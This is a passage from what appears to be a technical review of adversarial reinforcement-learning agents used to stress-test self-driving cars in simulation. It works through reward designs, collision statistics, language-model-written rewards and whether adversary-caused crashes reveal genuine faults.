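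The reward's two halves conflict. The driving half is highest at full speed, so the lead car loses some of it whenever it brakes. Doreste and colleagues intended this to discourage crashes that the ego vehicle could not avoid. But the driving half is worth at most 1 point per step, which can't offset the 5.01 points the lead car loses by pulling away. It mostly affects how the lead car closes the gap, by rewarding the highest speed that is still slower than the ego vehicle's.

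They trained ten adversaries for 2,000 episodes each. In the tests, the ego vehicle crashed in 95% of episodes on average, and in at least 90% against every one of the ten. When the car ahead picked its actions at random, the figure was 39%. Some crashes happened when both cars changed lanes at the same moment. In others the ego vehicle kept its lane and the adversary moved into it. (Doreste and colleagues then retrained the ego vehicle against its adversary.)

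The comparison with a random driver shows that the adversary learned something, but not that starting from a copy of the ego vehicle helped, because the experiment did not include an adversary trained from random weights with the same reward. The experiment also left out a comparison with the unmodified copy, which would have shown how much of the effect came from the new reward.

### Two metres at highway speed

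The 95% also calls for caution because the cars started very close together. Doreste and colleagues report that the lead car began each test 0.5 to 2 metres ahead, with both cars at random speeds between 20 and 30 metres per second. At 25 metres per second, a car covers 2 metres in 0.08 seconds. The follower in the highway test of Kuutti and colleagues aimed for a two-second gap, which is 50 metres at that speed.

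Suppose both cars start in the same lane, 2 metres apart, and the ego vehicle is 5 metres per second faster. They touch after 0.4 seconds, before either network makes its second decision. To avoid this by braking alone, the ego vehicle would have to slow at

$$\frac{(\Delta v)^2}{2d}=\frac{5^2}{2\times 2}=6.25\ \text{m/s}^2$$

from the first instant, which is an emergency stop. At 0.5 metres it would need 25 m/s², which no ordinary car can manage. So a good share of the crashes behind the random driver may have been settled by the starting positions, and the adversary's contribution is closer to the rise from 39% to 95% than to the whole 95%.

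The reported gap is also hard to reconcile with the 1% failure rate. If the tests with the rule-based car began in the same way, the ego vehicle should have hit that car fairly often too. Either those tests started differently or the published gap isn't the one the simulator used. Until someone settles this, the 95% is weak evidence of how a vehicle would perform at a normal following distance.

The adversary in *Dynasto* (2026) receives the same eight numbers and is rewarded for failures that meet a formal definition of validity. A separate step then replays the recorded attacks from different starting conditions to find more failures.

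Doreste and colleagues warned that their reward might not suit other kinds of road, and a later experiment supports this warning. In *Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) adapted the method to a junction without signals, where it caused collisions in only 6% of episodes.

### A dial for aggression

Guo and colleagues wanted an adversary whose strength a tester could adjust. Their system, ExamPPO, trains one surrounding car to act as an "examiner" that can slow down, cruise or speed up. Its name comes from proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Here the ordinary driver and the aggressive one are two ends of a single policy. A strength parameter $\alpha$, between 0 and $\pi/2$ (or 0° and 90°), sets the balance:

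$$r=\sin(\alpha)\,r_{\text{adv}}+\cos(\alpha)\,r_{\text{eff}}+\omega_p\,r_{\text{penalty}}+\omega_c\,r_{\text{collision}}$$

The adversarial reward $r_{\text{adv}}$ increases when the examiner stays close to the ego vehicle, slows it down, brakes hard near it or blocks its path. The efficiency reward $r_{\text{eff}}$ increases when the examiner makes progress and decreases when it stalls. The penalty applies when the examiner leaves the road, and the two $\omega$ terms are fixed weights.

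At the mildest of the five levels tested, $\alpha$ is 9°, so the adversarial reward has a weight of $\sin 9°\approx 0.16$ and the efficiency reward has a weight of $\cos 9°\approx 0.99$. At the strongest level, 81°, the weights swap. Both weights are about 0.71 at 45°.

The weights multiply rewards of very different sizes, though, so a weight of 0.16 on $r_{\text{adv}}$ doesn't mean that aggression supplies 16% of the reward. Driving at full speed earns an efficiency reward of only 0.1, while blocking the ego vehicle's path earns 0.8 before a further weight inside $r_{\text{adv}}$. If that inner weight were 1, blocking would add $0.16\times 0.8\approx 0.13$ even at the mildest level, slightly more than the 0.10 for full speed.

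Unlike the sine and cosine, the collision term changes abruptly with the angle. The examiner loses 1 point for a collision at angles up to 27°, the second level, and gains 1 point at larger angles.

During training, each episode used one of the five levels at random, and the network received $\alpha$ as an input. A tester can therefore change the level without retraining. Guo and colleagues tried the examiner against three ego vehicles at the junction, then tried the rule-based one on a highway and at a merge. These are the collision rates:

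| Ego vehicle and road | 9° | 27° | 45° | 63° | 81° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based, junction | 2% | 0% | 28% | 96% | 98% |
| Neural network, junction | 0% | 0% | 44% | 100% | 96% |
| Neural network with memory, junction | 30% | 24% | 32% | 98% | 98% |
| Rule-based, highway | 0% | 0% | 20% | 12% | 80% |
| Rule-based, merge | 0% | 0% | 8% | 18% | 16% |

High aggression settings are clearly more dangerous than low ones, but the two lowest are nearly alike, and most of the rise in danger at the junction comes after the collision penalty has become a bonus. The weights change at the same time, so the experiment can't separate their effect from that of the bonus. Running the high settings with the penalty left in place would separate the two effects.

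The same setting of $\alpha$ also has different effects on different roads. At 63°, the rule-based vehicle almost always crashed at the junction. On the highway it crashed in about one episode in eight but completed only 46% of its drives, so the examiner was obstructing it in other ways. Setting $\alpha$ determines the reward, but a tester still has to measure how hard the resulting test is.

This affects how vehicles are ranked. Guo and colleagues raise the level until a vehicle fails, and conclude that the vehicle driven by the network with memory is the most robust of the three. But it crashed in 30% of the mildest tests, where the other two hardly ever crashed.

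They also credit much of ExamPPO's strength to attention, a network component that learns which parts of its input to weigh most heavily. Against the neural-network vehicle at 45°, the examiner caused collisions in 96% of episodes with attention and 42% without it. But the table above gives 44% with attention for what appears to be the same vehicle, junction and level. The 96% and 44% figures should agree, so the benefit of attention is uncertain.

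An agent can be made more aggressive by having it push harder or start sooner, and Wang, Ma and Lai (2026) test the two separately in *Generating Test Cases for Autonomous Vehicles With Controllable Levels of Difficulty*. Their ego vehicle tries to change lanes while a car behind it in the target lane tries to close the gap. This car's aggressiveness, $\alpha$, ranges from 0 to 50. In one version, the weight on obstruction is $\alpha/50$ and the weight on comfortable driving is $1-\alpha/50$, so the car accelerates harder as $\alpha$ rises. In the other, the car begins to interfere when the ego vehicle is within $20+\alpha$ metres, so the range grows from 20 to 70 metres.

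At each step, the blocking car predicts where each available acceleration would put it one step later and picks the one with the highest score, without using a trained network. As Wang and colleagues raised $\alpha$ through 11 levels, the ego vehicle completed fewer lane changes and took longer over those it did complete, under both definitions. It never crashed, and every failure came from waiting for a safe gap until time ran out. Raising $\alpha$ therefore tests the vehicle's ability to complete a manoeuvre under pressure more than its safety.

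### Normal traffic that turns hostile nearby

ExamPPO's examiner keeps one level of aggression for a whole episode, whereas the dual-modal driver model of Wu and colleagues changes its behaviour with distance. Each NPC drives normally until it is within 22.5 metres ahead of or behind the ego vehicle and no more than two lanes to either side, then becomes adversarial. NADE, an earlier test environment that Doreste and colleagues describe, also occasionally switches a background car into an adversarial mode.

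A single network handles both modes. It receives a five-layer grid of the surrounding road that shows where other vehicles are and how they are moving. The fifth layer marks the ego vehicle's position only when the NPC is inside the zone. Outside the zone, that layer is all zeros, so the NPC cannot tell which vehicle is under test.

The first two stages of training taught ordinary driving. In the third, 12 copies of the network drove around a frozen ego vehicle. Each copy kept its normal reward, including a 3-point penalty for any collision. Copies inside the zone also shared a reward for reducing the space ahead of the ego vehicle and the space it could use to change lanes.

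This method keeps the collision penalty, which Doreste and colleagues removed and the upper levels of ExamPPO turn into a bonus. It rewards an NPC for leaving the ego vehicle less room and penalises it for colliding or for moving into a lane where another vehicle is within 10 metres. In one test, an NPC pulled in ahead of the ego vehicle while a second NPC began moving into the lane beside it. The ego vehicle swerved towards that lane, kept going after the second NPC had crossed the lane line, and hit that NPC.

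The tests used 15 NPCs on a four-lane highway in CARLA and ran for 500 rounds. Wu and colleagues counted crashes and near-crashes, which they defined as moments when the ego vehicle was less than half a second from a collision at its current closing speed.

| NPC driver | Crashes | Near-crashes | Incidents per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based lane changer | 62 | 67 | 0.26 |
| Earlier learned driver, no adversarial mode | 104 | 41 | 0.29 |
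| Dual-modal driver | 206 | 223 | 0.86 |

The last column shows what Wu and colleagues call efficiency. The dual-modal driver scores almost three times as high as the earlier learned driver. Most of the gain comes from near-crashes, which rose more than fivefold, while crashes only doubled.

To check realism, they compared the simulated traffic with highD, a set of drone recordings of German highways. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical, was 0.007 for speed and 0.132 for time to collision during lane changes. They describe this as more than 85% similarity, apparently by subtracting the larger number from 1.

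These figures cover all the NPCs, most of which were driving in normal mode at any given time. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and present the figures as a measure of the traffic as a whole. A handful of attackers could drive very strangely without changing them much. *WorldOcc* (2026), a more recent simulator with a learned adversary, measures the controlled cars directly. It records how often they are mostly off the drivable area and how often a safety brake has to stop them from hitting something other than the ego vehicle. This is a better check on the attackers, though it would miss a legal manoeuvre that no human driver would make.

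### Planning the attack instead of learning it

An NPC can respond to the ego vehicle without a trained policy. *DYNNPC* (Lu, Tian and colleagues, 2024, revised 2026) gives each NPC a yielding, overtaking or adversarial strategy, and ordinary planning software plans its driving during the run.

Before a run, a genetic algorithm creates the test by altering and recombining earlier tests that came close to a failure. It chooses the weather, the traffic lights, the ego vehicle's route, and each NPC's starting position, speed and strategy. During the run, each NPC predicts the ego vehicle's path, assuming that its speed stays constant. The NPC looks for a permitted manoeuvre that crosses that path, such as a left turn at a junction, then calculates when the ego vehicle will occupy the stretch of road where the paths overlap. A yielding NPC plans to arrive after the ego vehicle has left, and an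 overtaking one plans to arrive first. An adversarial NPC plans to be there at the same time, and when it finishes one manoeuvre, it plans another.

Rules limit what the planner can choose. NPCs must obey red lights, signal their lane changes and stay off solid lines. By default, they may change lanes or brake in front of the ego vehicle only if they are at least 30 metres away.

Lu and colleagues tested Apollo 8.0, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, with its perception system running. They counted collisions, crossed lines, red-light violations and failures to reach the destination. With the help of diagnostic software and human reviewers, they then picked out the violations that the ego vehicle had caused. The table shows averages from 12-hour runs on a straight road with at most four vehicles:

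| NPC strategies | Violations | Caused by the ego vehicle | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yielding only | 228.8 | 185.4 | 81% |
| Adversarial only | 424.4 | 291.0 | 69% |
| Overtaking only | 161.0 | 38.8 | 24% |
| Mixed | 190.2 | 153.4 | 81% |

The adversarial strategy predictably caused the most failures, but the polite drivers were also surprisingly effective at exposing faults. Apollo predicted the movement of slow vehicles badly. In one case, an oncoming car was turning left so slowly that Apollo labelled it "Ignored", drove straight on and hit it. Apollo also got stuck behind slow traffic and failed to finish its route in time. Training an adversary only to cause crashes would not reward it for exposing this second fault.

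Mixing the strategies produced fewer violations than using the adversarial strategy alone, but more varied ones. Across both road types and all repeated runs, Lu and colleagues found 20 distinct kinds of failure with the mixture and 16 with adversarial NPCs only. The variety is probably more useful to a developer looking for bugs than more examples of the same crash.

The 30-metre limit can also be adjusted. Raising it from 20 to 40 metres cut the average number of violations per run from 404.8 to 82.8, but increased the share caused by the ego vehicle from 35% to 95%. The 30-metre limit produced the most kinds of failure per run, with 9.5 compared with 7.0 at 20 metres and 5.5 at 40.

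DynNPC found more failures caused by the ego vehicle than four rival methods did, but all four set their NPCs' behaviour before the run began, and none used a learned adversary. The comparison is good evidence that having NPCs react during the run helps find these failures, but it does not show whether planning the reactions works better than learning them.

### What the tester can set

The five methods offer different controls, and some take effect only before training.

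| Method | What the tester sets | When | Trained adversary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doreste and colleagues | Balance of driving and closing in | Before training | Yes |
| Guo and colleagues | Strength of aggression, 9° to 81° | At each test | Yes |
| Wu and colleagues | Size of the hostile zone, reward for squeezing | Before training | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues | How hard or how early to block, 0 to 50 | At each test | No |
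| Lu and colleagues | Each NPC's strategy, minimum distance in metres | At each test | No |

Testers may need to train a new adversary for a new release of the vehicle's software, but they can use a planned adversary immediately. The planned adversary's settings are also easier to interpret, because a minimum distance of 30 metres means the same thing on every road, unlike an $\alpha$ of 63°.

A planned adversary, however, can use only the attacks its designers built in. In work by Kuutti and colleagues, the lead car learned to make the follower accelerate and then to brake at the worst moment. DynNPC assumes that the ego vehicle will hold its speed, so it could produce that attack only by accident.

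## What goes into a hand-made reward, and how does it go wrong?

A trained adversary can discover attacks nobody planned, but a person usually designs its reward. The simplest choice is a sparse reward, which gives 1 point for a collision and 0 for everything else. This rewards the tester's goal directly, and the tester doesn't need a theory of how crashes happen. But the adversary has nothing to learn from until it causes a crash.

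### Waiting for the first crash

Many adversaries learn by estimating the total future reward of each possible action. As with VCAT's value network, training moves each estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of what comes next. If the estimates start near zero and every reward so far has been zero, the estimates for braking, accelerating and changing lanes all stay near zero, which gives the adversary little reason to prefer one. The first crash raises the estimate for the action just before it. Later updates carry that value back to earlier actions, one step at a time.

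An untrained NPC can take many episodes to cause its first crash. If it causes one in every 1,000 episodes on average, the formula that Kalra and Paddock applied to road miles gives about 3,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash. Near misses don't help the NPC learn, because a miss by 10 centimetres earns the same zero reward as a miss by 100 metres.

*CRASH* (Kulkarni, Zhang and Behl, 2024) tested the sparse reward on a two-lane highway with one ego vehicle and one NPC. The NPC could start in any of eight positions: three behind the ego vehicle, three ahead of it, and one on each side. When it always started behind and to the left, it quickly learned to speed up and hit the ego vehicle from behind. Learning was slower when the NPC could start in any of the three positions behind, and slower still with all eight. This is likely because speeding up no longer worked from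 every position, since an NPC that starts ahead has to slow down or change lanes instead.

The usual remedy is reward shaping, which adds terms that give the NPC points for progress towards a crash. CRASH is a clear example. Other remedies include VCAT's bonus for curiosity and the hierarchical methods that Rahmani and colleagues describe, which split the decision between a higher-level policy and a lower-level one.

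### Working through the reward in CRASH

Kulkarni and colleagues combined three terms:

$$r = 400\,r_c + 4\,r_x + 1\,r_y$$

The collision term $r_c$ is 1 when the cars collide and 0 otherwise. The other two depend on the time to collision, $r_x$ along the road and $r_y$ across it. For the lengthwise term,

$$\lambda_x=\frac{\Delta x}{\Delta v_x},\qquad r_x=\frac{-\operatorname{sign}(\lambda_x)}{1+e^{\,a-b\lambda_x}}$$

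where $\Delta x$ is the NPC's position minus the ego vehicle's and $\Delta v_x$ is the difference in their speeds, taken the same way round. While the gap is shrinking, these two have opposite signs, so $\lambda_x$ is negative and the NPC earns points. While the gap is growing, it loses points. The sideways term has the same form.

Kulkarni and colleagues tuned the constants $a$ and $b$ but did not publish them. This example assumes $a=0$ and $b=1$. The ego vehicle is travelling at 25 metres per second. The NPC is in the next lane, 15 metres behind and 4 metres to the side, travelling at 30 metres per second and drifting towards the ego vehicle's lane at 2 metres per second. Then $\lambda_x=-15/5=-3$ seconds and $\lambda_y=-4/2=-2$ seconds, and the reward for that step is

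$$4\times\frac{1}{1+e^{3}}+\frac{1}{1+e^{2}}\approx 0.19+0.12=0.31$$

The table compares this with three other moments.

| Moment | $\lambda_x$ | $\lambda_y$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 metres behind, closing at 5 m/s | −3 s | −2 s | 0.31 |
| One second later, 10 metres behind | −2 s | −1 s | 0.75 |
| 15 metres behind, falling back at 5 m/s | +3 s | −2 s | −3.69 |
| Collision | – | – | about 400 |

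The collision weight has to be large because an NPC can earn approach points without ever crashing. For example, an NPC could start 10 metres behind the ego vehicle in the same lane and always approach at a speed that would close the remaining gap in one second. It slows as it gets nearer, so the gap shrinks to 3.7 metres after one second and 1.4 after two, but never reaches zero. Its time to collision stays at one second, and the lengthwise term earns it 1.08 points per step. If the collision weight were 4, four steps would earn more than a crash. With a weight of 400, it takes about 370 steps to earn as much as a crash.

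The formula also penalizes retreat more than it rewards approach. With these constants, the penalty for falling back at 5 metres per second is 20 times the reward for closing at the same speed. The exact ratio depends on $a$ and $b$, but the penalty is larger for any positive $b$. The reward jumps where the speeds match, from almost nothing for an NPC that closes very slowly to a loss of almost 4 points per step for one that falls back very slowly.

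This reward would discourage the attack that Kuutti and colleagues found, in which the lead car sometimes accelerated away so that the follower would speed up after it. The NPC loses between 2 and 4 points for every step it spends pulling away. A crash at the end would more than make up for the lost points, but the NPC would have to complete the whole manoeuvre by chance before it could learn that.

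Kulkarni and colleagues tried several sets of weights against the rule-based planner and kept 400, 4 and 1 because the NPC learned best with them across all starting positions. They judged this by the NPC's accumulated reward, an awkward measure because changing the weights also changes its scale. Crash rates would have allowed a fairer comparison between the shaped rewards and the sparse one.

After settling the weights, Kulkarni and colleagues ran ten training trials of 10 million steps each. The NPC then caused a crash in 97% of episodes against the rule-based planner, which used the Intelligent Driver Model and a companion rule for changing lanes, and in 90% against a planner trained by reinforcement learning. So weights tuned against one planner also worked against another on the same road. But these figures count every collision equally, including those in which the NPC drove into the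 ego vehicle. The team did not add a reward for crashes that are clearly the ego vehicle's fault, leaving that to future work.

### A speeding car, then a weaving one

Most papers report only the final reward. In *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Srinivasan, Paras and Bera also describe the problems they had while designing theirs. These problems arose in the ego vehicle's driving reward, before they had trained any adversary, but an adversary whose reward includes driving terms could develop the same ones.

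| Reward for the ego vehicle | What it learned to do | What they changed |
|---|---|---|
| Points for every second at any forward speed | Avoid collisions but drive too cautiously | Rewarded acceleration and high speed instead |
| A large reward for high speed | Speed up constantly and soon crash | Made the speed reward much smaller |
| A smaller reward for high speed | Switch endlessly between two or three empty lanes | Added a reward for the right-hand lane |

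The final version gave 0.5 points per step for accelerating or holding top speed and 0.3 for staying in the right-hand lane, and subtracted 1 for a collision. The vehicle had weaved because, before the lane term was added, every empty lane was worth the same and changing lanes carried no penalty, so nothing in the reward favored staying in one lane.

With the final numbers, a vehicle at top speed in the right-hand lane earns 0.8 points per step, so two such steps more than offset the penalty for a collision. The main deterrent to crashing is that it ends the episode, so the vehicle can't earn any more points.

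Srinivasan and colleagues first trained the ego vehicle among rule-based cars on a four-lane highway. They then trained adversarial cars against the trained vehicle, using the reward described earlier, which depends only on who collides. Because that reward is sparse, they saved the episodes in which the ego vehicle failed and used them to balance the training data. Finally, they trained a new ego vehicle among the adversaries.

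The adversaries lowered the original vehicle's total reward. In 100 test runs on a three-lane highway with adversarial traffic, the retrained vehicle earned more on average than the original and lasted for more steps. The drop in reward is hard to interpret because Srinivasan and colleagues don't report crash rates, and a vehicle stuck in slow traffic outside the right-hand lane loses 0.8 points per step even if it hits nothing. The hand-made weights therefore affected the measured result as well as the training.

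Their adversary's reward leaves out part of what they wanted. They wanted the adversary to drive properly while making the ego vehicle fail, and they describe a personal reward for keeping to its own path, like the one Wachi's adversaries received. But the published total reward includes only collision outcomes, so an adversary that weaves across the highway is penalized only if it crashes alone.

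### Every term is a guess about failure

Shaping rewards an NPC for behaviour that the designer expects to lead to a failure, so it can target only failures the designer has thought of. For example, a term that rewards closing the gap to the tested vehicle steers the NPC away from finding any weakness that appears only when traffic moves away from that vehicle.

Cai, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Stress Test for Autonomous Vehicle via Series Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, show how such guesses accumulate. Their starting reward gave an NPC 100 points for a collision. If the episode ended without one, the NPC lost a fixed amount plus an amount that grew with its final distance from the ego vehicle. On every other step it lost

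$$c_1\,|v_{\text{ego}}|+c_2\,|a_{\text{NPC}}|+\delta\,r_{\text{rule}}$$

The $c_1$ term penalizes the NPC for the ego vehicle's speed, on the theory that an attacker should interfere with its victim. The NPC can avoid this penalty without causing a crash by stopping the ego vehicle. The $c_2$ term discourages sudden acceleration, and the last term discourages breaking traffic rules.

This reward led to many collisions that revealed nothing about the ego vehicle, so Cai and colleagues added a term for moments when the ego vehicle failed to keep a safe distance. The average share of such moments rose from 1.79% to 3.55%. The attacks were still too similar, so the researchers replaced the fixed 100 points with a measure of novelty. They trained 100 adversaries in sequence and kept a library of up to 15 attacks. Each new crash earned points according to how much its path and speed differed from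 those in the library.

The novelty term roughly tripled the average difference between attacks but slightly reduced the number of collisions that revealed a fault. The reward now had seven constants to set. Cai and colleagues also had to train separate adversaries for their two situations, a left turn across oncoming traffic and a pedestrian crossing, which they list as a limitation.

Weights chosen for one kind of road may not work on another, because the terms they multiply can mean something different there. CRASH gives its lengthwise term a weight of 4 and its sideways term a weight of 1, which suits a straight highway, where cars usually collide lengthwise. If an NPC crosses the ego vehicle's path at a right angle, its own motion is all sideways, so it affects only the term with the smaller weight. On a roundabout, the lengthwise direction changes continuously. The method of Doreste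 and colleagues lost most of its effect when Guo and colleagues moved it from a highway to a junction.

A formal specification can replace part of the guesswork. *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios* (Chang, Vargas and colleagues, 2026) specifies the adversary's goal in temporal logic, a notation for stating what must happen at some time or hold at all times. The adversary succeeds if other vehicles come closer together than a safe distance at some point and the adversary itself stays safe throughout. The final reward depends on whether the episode met that condition.

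The final reward is still sparse, so Chang and colleagues added points on every step for moving forward and for speed, with weights chosen by hand. Neither term depends on the other vehicles. On a multi-lane highway, their adversary produced an average of 155 failures per 1,000 simulations, compared with 118 for cross-entropy search, which repeatedly samples manoeuvres from a template and shifts the sampling towards the most successful ones. When the adversary led a line of cars in a single lane, it produced 104 failures, compared with 528 for the search. Chang and colleagues suggest that the template happened to suit this setup. The speed term may also have contributed, because a lead car that brakes to cause a pile-up loses speed points.

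### Asking a language model to write the reward

The main alternative to hand-tuning is to have a large language model write the reward as code. A model can produce many versions in minutes, which makes it practical for a tester to use a separate reward for each kind of failure.

Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *AED*, built a system of this kind with GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024. It works in five steps:

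1. The language model receives a description of the simulator and a type of accident, such as a collision while the ego vehicle is changing lanes to the left. It writes a fuller task description, with examples and criteria for deciding when the ego vehicle is at fault.
2. It writes six reward functions for that accident type.
3. The system trains adversaries with each of the six.
4. People compare the results, using written criteria and videos of the accidents, and pick the best and worst rewards. The best one is the basis for further refinement.
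5. A second neural network learns to tell the intended accidents from all the others, and the adversaries train again with its score added to the chosen reward.

One of the chosen rewards uses the kinds of terms a human designer would write. It checks that the ego vehicle was changing lanes to the left before the crash, limits how sharply the adversaries may steer and accelerate, and checks whether the ego vehicle was responsible.

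The network in the last step learns from pairs of recorded drives. In each pair, $\sigma^1$ ends in the intended type of accident with the ego vehicle at fault, and $\sigma^2$ ends in some other accident or one that the ego vehicle did not cause. If $R(\sigma)$ is the total score that the network gives a drive, the probability that it prefers $\sigma^1$ is

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2)=\frac{e^{R(\sigma^1)}}{e^{R(\sigma^1)}+e^{R(\sigma^2)}}$$

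Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives 88%. Training adjusts the network to raise this probability across all the pairs.

In one highway test against a vehicle trained by reinforcement learning, this extra training raised the share of recorded drives that ended in the intended left-lane-change accidents from 36.67% to 88.89%. With the language model's reward alone, 62.33% of the drives ended in accidents that did not count, even though the code included a test for responsibility.

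### How AED compares with a reward written by experts

Qiu and colleagues compared AED with VDARS, an earlier system that used one expert-designed reward. They tested three ego vehicles. The first planned by value iteration, which computes the best action from a model of the road. The second used a robust version that plans for errors in that model, and the third was the vehicle trained by reinforcement learning. The table shows selected results with two adversaries. Each figure is the share of runs that ended in the named accident with the ego vehicle at fault.

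| Road and accident | Ego vehicle | VDARS | AED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, left lane change | Value iteration | 34.24% | 100% |
| Highway, right lane change | Value iteration | 39.56% | 95.00% |
| Highway, rear-end | Value iteration | 2.28% | 60.56% |
| Highway, right lane change | Reinforcement learning | 0.00% | 100% |
| Roundabout, left lane change | Value iteration | 2.57% | 6.67% |
| Roundabout, rear-end | Reinforcement learning | 5.26% | 21.67% |
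| Roundabout, rear-end | Robust value iteration | 13.90% | 3.33% |

The fourth row is the best evidence that a hand-made reward can miss a failure entirely. VDARS never made that vehicle fail while changing lanes to the right, but an adversary with a different reward made it fail every time. A tester relying on VDARS alone could have concluded that the vehicle handled the manoeuvre safely.

The sizes of the other gaps are hard to interpret because AED trained a separate adversary for each type of accident, and the table gives each adversary's rate on its own type, whereas VDARS used the same reward throughout. VDARS's three highway rates against the value-iteration vehicle add up to 76%. If those figures come from the same adversaries, they caused failures in about three out of four runs, spread over several accident types. A fairer test would have had the human experts write three rewards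 too. Without that, the experiment can't separate the benefit of using a language model from the benefit of having one reward per accident type.

AED's advantage also depends on the road. Qiu and colleagues made 36 comparisons, covering both roads, three vehicles, three accident types, and two or three adversaries. AED had the higher rate in all 18 highway comparisons. On the roundabout, its rate was higher in 13, lower in four and tied in one, and never exceeded 25%. A language model can write a new reward for each road, but that reward may still work badly there.

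### The decisions that people still make

Qiu and colleagues conclude that AED designs rewards without human experts, but people still do important work in it. People write the criteria for which accidents count, watch the videos, and choose the best and worst of the six rewards. They also still have to guess what failure looks like, though they now do this by listing accident types instead of setting weights. They chose three types for the experiments, so AED could discover at most three. It would not have found a vehicle's tendency to stop dead in a roundabout, for example, however good the rewards were.

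*Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) removed the human judge. GPT-4o writes four rewards, the system trains an adversary briefly with each, and GPT-4o picks the best from the training statistics. It then uses that reward as a guide for writing the next four. The process took four rounds and 32 calls to the model.

Results were similar across the three highway tasks tested. When the ego vehicle was merging from an on-ramp, an adversary trained with a sparse win-or-lose reward succeeded in 33% of attempts, and one trained with the language model's reward succeeded in 53%. Extra training on the moments when the ego vehicle was most vulnerable raised this to 60%. But the adversary could succeed by causing either an unsafe manoeuvre or a failed merge, so in some of these attempts it may only have blocked the way.

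Here people contributed in advance, by defining success and writing the prompts. Writing the published example, for a game in which two simulated robots wrestle, required prior knowledge of reward design. Its instructions were to use one component for winning and another for staying upright, to balance them according to the current success rate, and to avoid letting any component dominate the total.

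Rewards written by GPT-4o can also contain ordinary programming mistakes. The reward that Jiang and colleagues publish for a penalty-kick game has 14 adjustable constants. One of them, a time penalty, is never included in the total in the printed code, so tuning it would have no effect.

Other systems have also had problems with reward quality. *DriveMind* (2025) describes Revolve, in which a language model writes driving rewards and an evolutionary algorithm keeps those that score best on a small set of drives labelled by people. *DriveMind* warns that the resulting code can be invalid or fit those few drives too closely. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) also has the language model invent the performance measures, which AED does not. The average reward function it produced failed, and finding a good one took repeated runs. This matters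 for adversarial traffic because every candidate reward needs its own training run.

Newer language models probably make fewer coding mistakes than GPT-4o, but better code would not determine what counts as a failure or which failures are worth looking for.

### Work since AED

According to *PlannerForge* (2026), recent surveys find that most papers on language models in driving tests are instead about generating scenarios, meaning the road, the vehicles and what they set out to do. *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* makes the same complaint about hand-made methods, that predefined threats don't expose unforeseen failures. Its language model takes a description of a harmless scene and uses traffic regulations and accident records to generate a plausible way for one road user to make it dangerous.

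This widens the range of failures testers can look for, since accident records contain crashes that a designer might not think of. But if the adversary then has to learn, it still needs a reward. In *PCASim* (2026), a language model creates the adversarial scenario from a library of earlier ones, and reinforcement learning controls both the ego vehicle and the adversaries.

*EvoDrive* (2026) deals with one of the hardest weights to choose, the balance between a strong attack and realistic driving. Its language-model agents propose candidates, test them in simulation and use the results to improve the next ones. The system keeps every candidate that no other candidate beats on both attack and realism, rather than combining the two into a single score. Suppose one candidate causes crashes in 80% of runs with a realism score of 0.5, and another causes them in 60% with a score of 0.9. EvoDrive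 would keep both so the tester could choose after seeing how each one drives, whereas a weighted sum would discard one beforehand.

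## Does a crash caused by the adversary reveal a fault in the vehicle?

A driver who is determined to hit another car usually can, whatever software the other car runs. A high collision rate may therefore reflect how freely the adversary can move more than how well the ego vehicle drives. The 97% collision rate in CRASH, and the 95% that Doreste and colleagues got with cars starting at most 2 metres apart, don't show how many of those crashes the ego vehicle would have avoided by driving better.

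A collision is avoidable if a competent driver in the ego vehicle's place could have prevented it. Blame depends on who broke the rules, so a collision can be avoidable even when the ego vehicle isn't to blame. If an NPC runs a red light 100 metres ahead, the NPC is to blame, but if the ego vehicle has room to stop and doesn't brake, it still has a fault that its engineers need to fix.

Whether a crash was avoidable also depends on when the competent driver takes over. A car that follows too closely may be unable to avoid hitting the car ahead once that car brakes, though it could have kept its distance a minute earlier.

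### When a cut-in leaves no escape

Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at speed $v_e$ when an NPC moves into its lane at a lower speed $v_n$. The ego vehicle reacts after $\rho$ seconds, then brakes at a rate $b$. If the NPC holds its speed, the ego vehicle can avoid it by braking only if the gap is at least

$$d_{\text{hold}}=(v_e-v_n)\rho+\frac{(v_e-v_n)^2}{2b}$$

If the NPC instead brakes to a standstill at the same rate $b$, the gap has to be at least

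$$d_{\text{stop}}=v_e\,\rho+\frac{v_e^2-v_n^2}{2b}$$

For an ego vehicle travelling at 30 m/s, an NPC at 20 m/s, a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and hard braking at 7 m/s², $d_{\text{hold}}$ is 12.1 metres and $d_{\text{stop}}$ is 50.7 metres.

Braking can't prevent the crash at distances below 12.1 metres, but always can above 50.7 metres. Between those distances, the outcome depends on what the NPC does next. For example, an adversary can cut in at 20 metres and then brake hard. These distances account only for braking, and the ego vehicle might still avoid the crash by steering into an empty lane.

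Even an unavoidable crash gives some information about how the vehicle responded. If the gap is 10 metres and the NPC holds its speed, a vehicle that brakes as described hits the NPC at a relative speed of 5.5 metres per second, while one that does nothing hits it at 10.

If the reward counts all collisions equally, an adversary that can choose its gap has a strong incentive to cut in at less than 12 metres. This fits the results of Lu and colleagues, who found that raising the minimum cut-in distance led to fewer failures, but that those failures were fairer.

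### Limiting what the adversary can do

The most direct remedy is to prevent the adversary from making unfair moves. In the highway test, Kuutti and colleagues barred the lead car from steering, braking harder than 6 m/s² or leaving a set speed range. They contrast it with Behzadan and Munir's earlier adversary, which had no such limits and ran into its target from behind at high speed.

The stopping-distance formula supports the view that the follower was at fault. At 30 metres per second, a two-second gap is 60 metres. On the most slippery road in the tests, the follower could brake at only about 3.9 m/s². Even if the lead car could brake at 6 m/s² on that road, a follower that responded at once would need a gap of about 40 metres. A driver who kept the two-second gap and watched the closing speed would have been safe.

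The speed limits varied between experiments, which shows what they cost in failures found. These are the average numbers of collisions in 2,500 drives:

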